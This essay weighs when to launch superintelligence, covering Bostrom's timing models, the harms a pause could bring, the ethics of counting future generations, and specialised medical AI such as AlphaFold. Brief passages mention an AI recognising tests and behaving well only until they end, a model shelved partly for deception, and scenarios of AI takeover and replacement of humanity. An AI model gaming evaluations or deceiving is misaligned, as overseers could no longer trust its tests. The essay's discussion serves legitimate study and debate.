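| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 7.8 years | 8.7% |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | 5.6 years | 14.3% |
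| Also, extra years add less and less value | 6.5 years | 11.6% |

Discounting makes people more cautious because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. It hardly changes the best wait here. But if the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97%, when a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year, to 44% with discounting.

A better life after launch is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best plan in this example would be to wait about four years and launch at a risk of 20%, because waiting would still improve the chance of reaching it. The prospect of a much better life can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that it favors an earlier launch, because an impatient person dislikes any delay in reaching that life.

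The last refinement accounts for people's reluctance to risk their lives for a chance to double their remaining years. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics and makes the value of a life proportional to its length (discounted and adjusted for quality) raised to the power 0.74. Doubling the length then multiplies the value by only 1.67, so a person would need at least a 60% chance of success to accept the bet. This delays the launch only slightly. However, nobody has experience of choosing between lives of 500 and 1,000 years, so estimates based on ordinary lifespans may not predict such choices well.

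### Moving fast, then pausing

So far, safety progress has been steady. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then examine the real system instead of guessing at its design, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

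If such a system existed today with a 50% risk of killing everyone, and the third stage reduced that risk by 5% a year, the best pause would be 1.3 years. The risk would by then have roughly halved, to 26%. Under the model, it would be better to launch at that point because further waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the delay.

These rates are illustrative rather than measured, and they largely determine the model's results. Of the 44 pauses in Bostrom's main table for this model, 32 end exactly when one of his assumed stages ends. The model gives a good reason to save a pause for when safety work is most productive, but it can't establish how many months that pause should last.

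If people can also control how soon the system is built, the best plan in the model is often to hurry. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, while the risk fell by 5% a year from 50%. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends heavily on rapid safety progress once the system is built. If researchers couldn't learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, hurrying would sacrifice years of safety work and gain only an earlier launch.

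Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than setting a date in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and seven risks from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Passing that test lowers the estimate to 24%, and failing it raises the estimate to 64%. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

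In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. The benefits are modest partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent tests that can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will act on the results. His model also leaves out the possibility that a system could recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which would make a pass much less reassuring.

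Progress in medicine would justify a longer pause. If people stopped ageing before the launch, the 1.3-year pause would become 6.3 years, or 14.9 if each year counted only 1.5% less than the one before. A firm prospect of such treatments would also justify waiting longer. If people could be confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. However, nearly superintelligent systems might make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. That would favour a shorter pause, and Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in death rates at that stage is more likely than a sudden fall.

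### How a pause could backfire

In all these models, a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Nobody has that much control. Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits.

A pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. If people ignore warnings about AI and no disaster follows, perhaps nobody will listen to the next warning. Campaigning for a pause could also radicalise some supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers.

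Another problem is that a pause may stop only some of the work. Development could move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret projects. An exemption for national security would shift it towards the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. A campaign for a pause might intensify international competition by drawing attention to the technology's importance, and countries that signed an agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden leap in AI more dangerous than steady progress. People would also have had less practice living with weaker systems.

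A badly designed pause might produce paperwork that slows useful applications and displaces real safety research. It could contribute to a recession in which people fight harder over limited resources. It could also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Enforcing the pause might require controls that remain in place after they are no longer needed.

Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, always for reasons that seem good at the time. It could happen even without procrastination if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged. Each group may reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades, and its successors may then prefer the same.

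The risks of a pause depend on who carries it out. A leading developer could use its lead over rivals for extra safety work, and the pause would end automatically when a rival caught up. But Bostrom thinks current leads last only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but this would increase the danger of bureaucracy and military takeover. An international ban with inspections would leave fewer places to continue the work, which makes it more effective but also more likely to become permanent. Bostrom sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

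The list is a useful guide to what to guard against, but Bostrom assigns no probabilities to the dangers, and several exist without a pause. Armed forces already want advanced AI, for example, and countries already compete over it. He acknowledges that a failed campaign for a pause might do some good, such as attracting money for safety research. He concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

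### The old, the sick and the young

The best launch date for the average person is not the best for everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Replacing the constant death rate with a realistic one shows how much people's best dates differ. In this example, the death rate is 0.05% a year at age 30 and doubles every eight years, the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, and success gives everyone another 1,400 years of life. Each person's best date is then as follows.

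| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.5 years | 0.8% |
| 50 | 12.3 years | 3.2% |
| 70 | 6.7 years | 11% |
| 85 | 3.1 years | 25% |

Launching on the date that suits either the 85-year-old or the 30-year-old makes the other much more likely to die before enjoying the results. On the 85-year-old's preferred date, she has a 61% chance of living to enjoy them, and the 30-year-old has a 75% chance. On the 30-year-old's preferred date, the 85-year-old's chance falls to 7% and the 30-year-old's rises to 97%.

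Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people close to death are among the worst off. This depends on whether we count people as worse off for having few years left, which gives more weight to the old, or for having lived few years so far, which gives more weight to the young. Bostrom rejects the second idea with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a medicine that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare whole lifespans, which in rich countries would probably also favour an earlier launch. The "full cup" view would favour a much later one, because the young would have most of a normal life to lose and the old would have little to gain.

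He also considers whether love for other people changes the answer. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. They might not in the example above, where the grandmother loses 54 percentage points if the launch moves from the earlier date to the later one, and each grandchild gains about 22. With three grandchildren, the family as a whole does better by waiting.

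### Objections to the model

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch makes people nearly ageless at once. Elsewhere in the paper he accepts that new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach the whole world, but he applies this only to systems short of superintelligence. A delay alone matters much less than how well the treatments work. If they arrived ten years after launch, the best risk level for launching in the main example would be 9.7% instead of 9.8%.

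| Average years left if launch succeeds | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 17% | 15.2 years | 1.7% |
| 60 | 33% | 12.1 years | 3.4% |
| 100 | 60% | 9.5 years | 6.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 8.2 years | 8.1% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |

The case for a fairly early launch still holds if superintelligence gives people another century or two instead of a millennium. The case is much weaker if superintelligence only cures diseases and doesn't slow ageing.

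The model also treats every failure as a quick death. One reader objected that a failed launch might be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used the AI to dominate everyone else forever. The objection matters even to someone who cares only about people alive today. If half of all failures left people living for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as a good life is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 65%. In the main example, the best plan would then be to wait 9.1 years and launch at a risk of 6.5%.

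Another reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. The arithmetic supports this. By this reasoning, a generation with an average of 30 years left should accept any gamble with more than about a 2% chance of giving it 1,400 years. If ten generations had each taken even a 50% risk of extinction, the chance that anybody would be alive today is about one in a thousand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth studying separately, and he thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it means readers would need to decide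 how much the other parts of ethics matter before treating the launch dates as recommendations.

A further objection is that Bostrom's model, like Jones's, treats a risk to everyone as no worse than the certain death of the same share of people. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model could equally be the expected share of people who die at launch. Few people would approve a plan to kill 97% of the world so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, yet the now-or-never calculation treats that plan as equivalent to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom answered that this calculation shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing people from letting technology advance, and that certain death for some would leave people with very unequal lives. Inequality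 is a real difference between the cases, but the other distinction is less convincing, because developers who launch a system they believe has a 10% chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology advance.

The developers would also be acting on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the longevity polls, in which few people wanted to live far past 100, give him some support.

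Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that the patient in his surgery analogy presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. He expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. But the analogy is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a launch would affect eight billion people at once. Even after a fair vote, a 30-year-old who voted to wait would face the same risk as an 85-year-old who voted to go ahead.

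## How future generations change the answer

Bostrom considers only people alive today when he works out his launch dates. Whether he can reasonably leave out everyone else depends on whether people who may never be born matter morally. Philosophers have defended two main answers.

### Person-affecting and impersonal views

One view is the person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts in his timing models. The philosopher Derek Parfit summarised the intuition behind it as "what is bad must be bad for someone", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Jan Narveson, also a philosopher, wrote that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". The best reason to agree is that someone who is never born cannot miss anything. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong anyone, however happy the child would have been.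 Extinction would still be terrible on this view, because it would kill eight billion people, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

The view's best-known difficulty is the *non-identity problem*. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived even slightly later, they would probably have had a different child. Large policies therefore change who is born. In Parfit's example, a community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries and leaves a much lower quality of life afterwards. If it had conserved them, different people would have been born, so conservation would not have made the people who live with the shortages better off. As long as their lives are worth living, the depletion was bad for nobody, yet most people think it was wrong. Launching superintelligence would also change who is born, so a launch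 that enriched everyone alive but left the people of 2300 poor would raise the same problem.

On an *impersonal view*, the lives of people who may or may not exist count too. The simplest version, the *total view*, ranks outcomes by the total amount of whatever makes life worth living. It easily handles non-identity cases, in which a choice changes who will exist. Suppose one pregnant woman can take a treatment that spares her child an illness, and another woman can have a healthy child only by postponing pregnancy, which means having a different child. Parfit thought the first should take the treatment, the second should wait, and the change of identity makes no difference, according to *The Repugnant Conclusion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

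But the total view also implies that enough extra people can make up for any loss in quality of life. If ten billion people each have 100 units of wellbeing, the total is one trillion. Two trillion people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice as much, so the second world is better according to the total view. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Some philosophers reply that it isn't repugnant, or that almost every credible theory implies something like it. Since both views have serious problems, it would be rash to risk everyone's life on either.

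### Astronomical Waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out what the total view implies about the pace of technology. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

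Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, even though each second of delay loses so many lives. A delay loses only the years it lasts, while extinction loses the whole future. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that future, or ten million years of delay. The number of lives lost per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally.

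The argument depends on giving distant lives nearly full weight. If each year counted 1% less than the one before, a year's delay would reduce the future's value by about 1%, so cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only about a year.

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in 2003. He noted that almost any important action changes who is conceived, so in practice the view covers hardly anyone except people already alive. If none of them could live to see the settlement of space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster he compared in scale to world poverty and disease. But he thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1% chance to a breakthrough that would keep some of them alive long enough. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore care about speed as well as safety. His 2026 paper develops that argument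 with numbers.

### Adding future people to the calculation

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. To include future people, let *V* be the number of years they would live, divided by the number of people alive now. Ten generations as large as today's population, each living 80 years, make *V* = 800. Suppose at first that superintelligence puts these future lives at risk but does nothing to improve or lengthen them. If a launch causes extinction with probability *p*, launching now beats never launching when

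(1 − *p*)(1,400 + *V*) > 40 + *V*, or *p* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *V*).

The last two columns of the table allow for waiting. They add *V* to what a successful launch secures in Bostrom's timing model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year. The figures for zero generations in these columns are Bostrom's, and the rest are new calculations.

| Future generations counted | *V* | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
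|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 10 | 800 | 62% | 9.6 years | 5.9% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 14% | 17 years | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.2% | 40 years | 0.007% |

Going from ten future generations to ten thousand cuts the break-even risk from 62% to 0.2%, but it lengthens the best wait only from about 10 years to about 40. The wait stays this short because, in the model, safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year. If safety work removed only 5% a year, the best wait with ten thousand generations would be about 240 years, too late to benefit anyone alive today.

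The table also assumes, pessimistically, that future people gain nothing. If they too lived 35 times longer, as people today do in Bostrom's example, the break-even risk would return to 97% however many generations we counted. (Jones's planner similarly accepts more risk for the sake of the future once AI lengthens lives.) But a return to 97% requires a world that can hold 35 times as many people at once. If resources limited the population to its present size, longer lives would mean fewer births and the same total number of years lived, so the low figures in the table would apply again unless those years were also better.

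Waiting may be the best choice even with a break-even risk of 97%. If superintelligence could make the future 35 times larger, a failed launch would also lose more, while waiting a few decades would lose very little of that future. Counting future generations is therefore a strong reason to wait until AI is safer. It is a reason never to build AI only if safety work stalls or later generations would gain nothing from AI.

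Later generations could also gain if superintelligence protected them from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out from such causes, early enough to lose nearly all of its future, and superintelligence would remove that danger. With ten thousand generations at stake, the break-even risk rises from 0.2% to about 10%. For a very long future, the break-even risk roughly equals the other extinction risk that superintelligence would remove.

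Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turns this comparison into a timing rule. Under this rule, humanity should launch AGI once waiting another year would raise the chance of a safe launch, in relative terms, by no more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when AI risk reaches about 0.4% if AI risk is falling by 20% a year, or 4.7% if it is falling by 2% a year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept even more.

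### The case against waiting for the far future

Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, thinks the far future should carry much less weight in this decision. He argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so nobody can credibly say what an AI policy will do over billions. In his view, delay would impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" in return for speculative benefits.

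This is a good objection to most claims about the far future, but a weaker one to claims about extinction. The effects of a housing policy fade or become impossible to trace, but extinction is permanent, so it is easy to predict that humanity would have no descendants. It is much harder to know how good their lives would have been. One reader also replied that Barnett can't cite uncertainty about the harms of AI and then treat its benefits as guaranteed. The size and timing of the medical gains from superintelligence are also uncertain.

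Barnett's more original argument is that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid might leave no intelligent life behind. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not leave the future that Bostrom wanted to protect empty of intelligent life. In *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, he had already argued that the usual case for delay depends on favouring the human species, rather than on impartial concern for wellbeing.

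This removes the far future from the calculation only if an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as a human one. Suppose ten thousand future generations are at stake. If the AI civilisation would be worthless, the break-even risk is 0.2%, as in the table. The break-even risk rises to 1.7% if the AI civilisation would be 90% as valuable as humanity's future, to 14% at 99%, and to 62% at 99.9%. David Denkenberger replied to Barnett that the two futures are extremely unlikely to have exactly equal value. The machines might have richer lives than people do, or no experiences at all. Barnett thinks the worry that they would have no experiences is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains could produce moral value. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the particular systems that killed everyone would have good lives.

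Barnett answered Denkenberger that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it. If people will eventually lose control anyway, alignment work gives humans extra time that is brief by astronomical standards, and it doesn't determine the value of the far future. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control is likely, but not that it is certain. If safety work today had even a 10% chance of keeping people in control permanently, the far future would still count for a tenth of its full value, which is more than enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. Barnett therefore needs to show that early decisions almost never have lasting effects, which is also hard to do given the difficulty of prediction that he stresses.

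He is more persuasive on the trade-offs for people now alive. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He estimates that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during those ten years. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die, or almost 8% of the population, and AI couldn't save all of them even if it arrived at once. But if it could, the delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight points to be worthwhile for people now alive, so one point is far too little.

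Counting future generations can reverse that verdict. If each person who dies during the delay loses 1,400 years of life, a ten-year delay loses about 110 life-years per person now alive. With a hundred future generations, cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 94, which nearly offsets the loss. With ten thousand, it gains about 8,000. Barnett and Bostrom could therefore agree on every fact about AI and medicine and still disagree about the delay if they count future generations differently.

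Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safe through widespread use, as people found problems and fixed them. That works when people survive a failure and can investigate it, but nobody would survive extinction. In January 2026, he added that the main support for believing today's models are only pretending to be aligned was "the bare logical possibility". Eight months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had shown high levels of deception. This gives the worry some support beyond logical possibility, though it doesn't prove that the model was hiding its goals.

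### Häggström's objection to counting only the living

Häggström has the opposite complaint, that Bostrom's 2026 paper gives future people no weight. He finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade others that future people matter. He objects that the restriction lets Bostrom tell critics who call the results reckless that the results are only what one ethical view implies, while policymakers may still read them as advice. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence could arrive before Bostrom publishes one that counts future people.

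Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's title and again near the beginning, and he had argued in 2003 that the two views lead to different advice. But Häggström is right that the paper doesn't stay a neutral exercise. Right after saying that his analysis supports no particular policy, Bostrom offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical upshot. A reader could easily remember the slogan and forget that the analysis behind it leaves out everyone not yet born.

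Häggström doesn't want governments to literally follow calculations based on astronomical numbers of future lives either. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. In 2016, Häggström wrote that he was "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians using this estimate to guide policy. They could use it to justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive, just as they could use the person-affecting calculation to justify an enormous risk to everyone who might live after them.

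### Positions in between

Some philosophers hold pluralist theories, which give weight both to benefits for particular people and to the overall value of the future. The simplest way to quantify this is to count each future year as a fraction of a present one. If ten thousand generations count at 1% of full weight, they matter as much as a hundred at full weight, and the break-even risk is 14% instead of 0.2%.

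Counting each future life-year as a small fraction of a present one can keep the future from determining the answer if humanity lasts thousands of generations, but not if it reaches the galactic scale Bostrom describes. If 10²³ people could each live 80 years, that would come to about 10¹⁵ life-years for every person now alive. Even if each counted for only a billionth of a present year, the break-even risk would be about 0.1%. People who want to give the future some weight without letting it determine the answer therefore need to limit its total weight. They could, for example, give up at most a tenth of their own expected years for its sake, as in one of the timing examples above.

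One can also accept that lives count only if they affect someone, but reject the idea that the living care only about their own years and those of people they know. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that this concern falls outside Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have such preferences, but leaves them out of his models. His argument that love between old and young roughly cancels out doesn't cover these preferences, because people who don't yet exist have no wishes to set against ours.

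The same formula can include this wish if *V* stands for how many years of life a person thinks humanity's survival is worth. Someone who values it at 40 years, the average remaining life, would still have a break-even risk of 94%, because 40 years is small compared with the 1,400 that superintelligence could offer. If superintelligence cured diseases without slowing ageing and added only eight years, the same person's break-even risk would fall from 17% to 9%. An ordinary wish for humanity to continue therefore makes a large difference if the medical gains are modest, but very little if superintelligence nearly ends ageing and people value every extra century as much as the first.

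Someone who thinks the far future matters most may still doubt that it settles what to do now. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that even if acting for the sake of the far future would have the best results, it doesn't follow that we ought to do it. He relies partly on the non-identity problem. Making the future better often changes who lives in it, so nobody could complain if we had chosen otherwise. This leaves room for duties to people now alive, including a duty not to gamble with their lives without their consent. That duty could rule out a risky early launch of advanced AI even if weighing the risks and benefits to existing people favoured one.

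## Whether the medical benefits can be had without the main risks

Jones and Bostrom both model AI as a single package of longer lives and extinction risk. Jones's planner adopts all of it or none of it, and Bostrom's chooses only when to launch. Weighing the package as a whole can make a poor choice look good. Suppose superintelligence would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 60, but with a 25% chance of killing everyone immediately. Expected remaining life would be 0.75 × 60 = 45 years, which beats 40. But if specialised medical AI could supply eight of those twenty extra years with only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expectation would be 0.99 × 48 = 47.5 years, so people should choose it over superintelligence if it is available.

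Whether people can get the medical benefits of advanced AI without its main risks depends on which capability produces the cures, which produces the danger, and whether developers can build the first without the second.

### Which capabilities heal and which endanger

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability in one system. He would allow "Tool AI", his term for systems that people can control and that lack at least one of these three properties.

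AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is a highly capable system that is neither general nor autonomous. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It can't write software, make plans or act in the world.

Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a warning from Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. AlphaFold lacks the abilities needed for that research, but Amodei's forecast of a century's medical progress in a decade depends on AI that does a biologist's whole job. A system that can choose a hypothesis, write the analysis code and learn from months of failed experiments could probably do AI research too. AI research might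 even be easier for it, because that work doesn't require growing cells.

So AlphaFold offers its benefits without the danger, but Amodei's "country of geniuses" probably would not. General models that only answer questions are a harder case. Aguirre would allow them, and a biologist could get a lot of help from one. But a programmer can turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions, so its safety depends partly on what people connect it to.

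### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Building the safer technology first is an example of *differential technological development*. Bostrom defined this in *Existential Risks* (2002) as slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. He thought people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Someone would evade any ban, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps which comes first. In biotechnology, for example, they could fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

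Bostrom applied the principle to AI in nearly the opposite way from Aguirre. He listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could help with many other threats and people would eventually have to face its dangers. The principle is therefore useful only after someone has decided which technologies are protective, so two people who accept it can want opposite policies.

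In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest that research funders and regulators delay technologies that increase a risk and advance safety, defensive or substitute technologies. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines these three types in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons, modifies the risky technology. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, limits the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute, such as solar power for coal, delivers the same benefit with less risk. Specialised medical AI would be a substitute for superintelligence, but only for its medical uses.

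The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are often indirect and mixed. This makes it easier to identify a medical tool worth speeding up than to decide which general model to slow down.

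Developing better medical tools is also easier to organise than holding back superintelligence, which requires nearly every capable developer to comply. A useful tool needs only one willing funder, such as a foundation. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But having these tools doesn't stop anyone from building the dangerous system as well.

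### The case for specialised tools

AlphaFold shows how much a narrow system can achieve. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs.

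Drago wants "AlphaFold for everything", meaning tools that outperform both people and more general AI at particular problems. He thinks that these tools, together with AI assistants loyal to individual users and widely distributed computing power, could cure cancer without replacing people, though he admits that this is speculative. He cites renewable energy as a precedent. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles. Ten doublings cut the price to about a ninth (0.8¹⁰), so early subsidies can make a lasting difference. The comparison is limited because solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, whereas a specialised tool may never make the discoveries that a general researcher would.

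In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes pursuing medical progress by giving powerful tools to the millions of existing scientists instead of building "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He concedes that immortality and a cure for every disease would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting has a large advantage over rushing, because people can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

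That last claim is true only if the wait is short. At today's death rate, about 15% of people now alive would die within twenty years, and perhaps half within fifty. Someone who values future generations can reply that nearly everyone who will ever benefit hasn't been born yet, but that is a poor answer to people who are now 70.

Aguirre is also less confident that the tools can be managed than that they are needed. In his March 2025 essay, he thought they were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of the time. The best systems are now considerably more powerful, so his reassurance applies to fewer of the tools.

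### What the Statement on Superintelligence would allow

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes the same distinction between tools and superintelligence. It opens by saying that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". It then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong" public support. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how much public support would be enough.

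The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Its prohibition would permit a system far better than any biologist at biology but unremarkable at everything else. It would apparently also permit human-level AGI, which Aguirre's essay would not. The system Amodei expects to cure most diseases falls near the boundary, so two signatories could disagree about whether the Statement prohibits it.

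Many of the signatories want the medical benefits. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants people to develop tools that cure diseases "rapidly". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, also quoted there, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because the proposal would require public support even for a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe.

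By mid-2026 the Statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The counts differ, but both are well above the 50,000 of November 2025. In the institute's American poll, 73% also supported robust regulation of AI. The poll doesn't show how many of the 64% who wanted superintelligence to wait would still agree if waiting delayed a treatment for ageing.

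In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

### Why the benefits may not separate

AlphaFold succeeded under unusually good conditions. DeepMind could train it on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades, and a regular competition tested predictions against unpublished structures. Ageing research has no comparable collection of right answers, since nobody has shown that any treatment slows ageing in people. If ageing consists of many interacting kinds of damage, narrow tools might describe each kind well and still leave scientists unsure which to treat first.

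General systems may be better than narrow ones at deciding what to investigate. In early 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its general model Gemini, proposed an explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already reached the same explanation after years of work. They had not yet published it, although one of their earlier papers contained part of it. This is one favourable case, but AlphaFold can't do this kind of open-ended work.

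The clinical evidence available in 2026 comes mainly from specialised systems, which produced both rentosertib and zasocitinib. But both molecules were designed before general models could have competed, and drugs that general models are helping to design now won't have comparable trial results for years. So these trials show that specialised systems can produce promising drugs, but they don't show that these systems are still ahead of general models.

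The two kinds of system also overlap. OpenAI and Retro Biosciences redesigned proteins for reprogramming cells using a specialised model that OpenAI had built from a small version of GPT-4o, one of its general models. Work on general AI therefore helped to produce a better biological tool. But GPT-4o is far from superintelligent, and developers could go on adapting models like it under the Statement's terms, so this example doesn't show that biology needs superintelligence.

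Funding is a more serious obstacle. A company can sell a general model to programmers, lawyers and biologists, while a tool for studying one disease has few customers. Barnett and colleagues expect autonomous agents to outcompete tools because agents offer "immense utility that mere AI tools cannot" (quoted by Drago). Aguirre replies that if rules limited the largest models, companies would put their resources into better, more specialised small ones. That seems plausible if the rules bind everyone. Without such rules, governments or charities would probably have to fund many of the medical tools, much as public money paid for most of the protein data behind AlphaFold.

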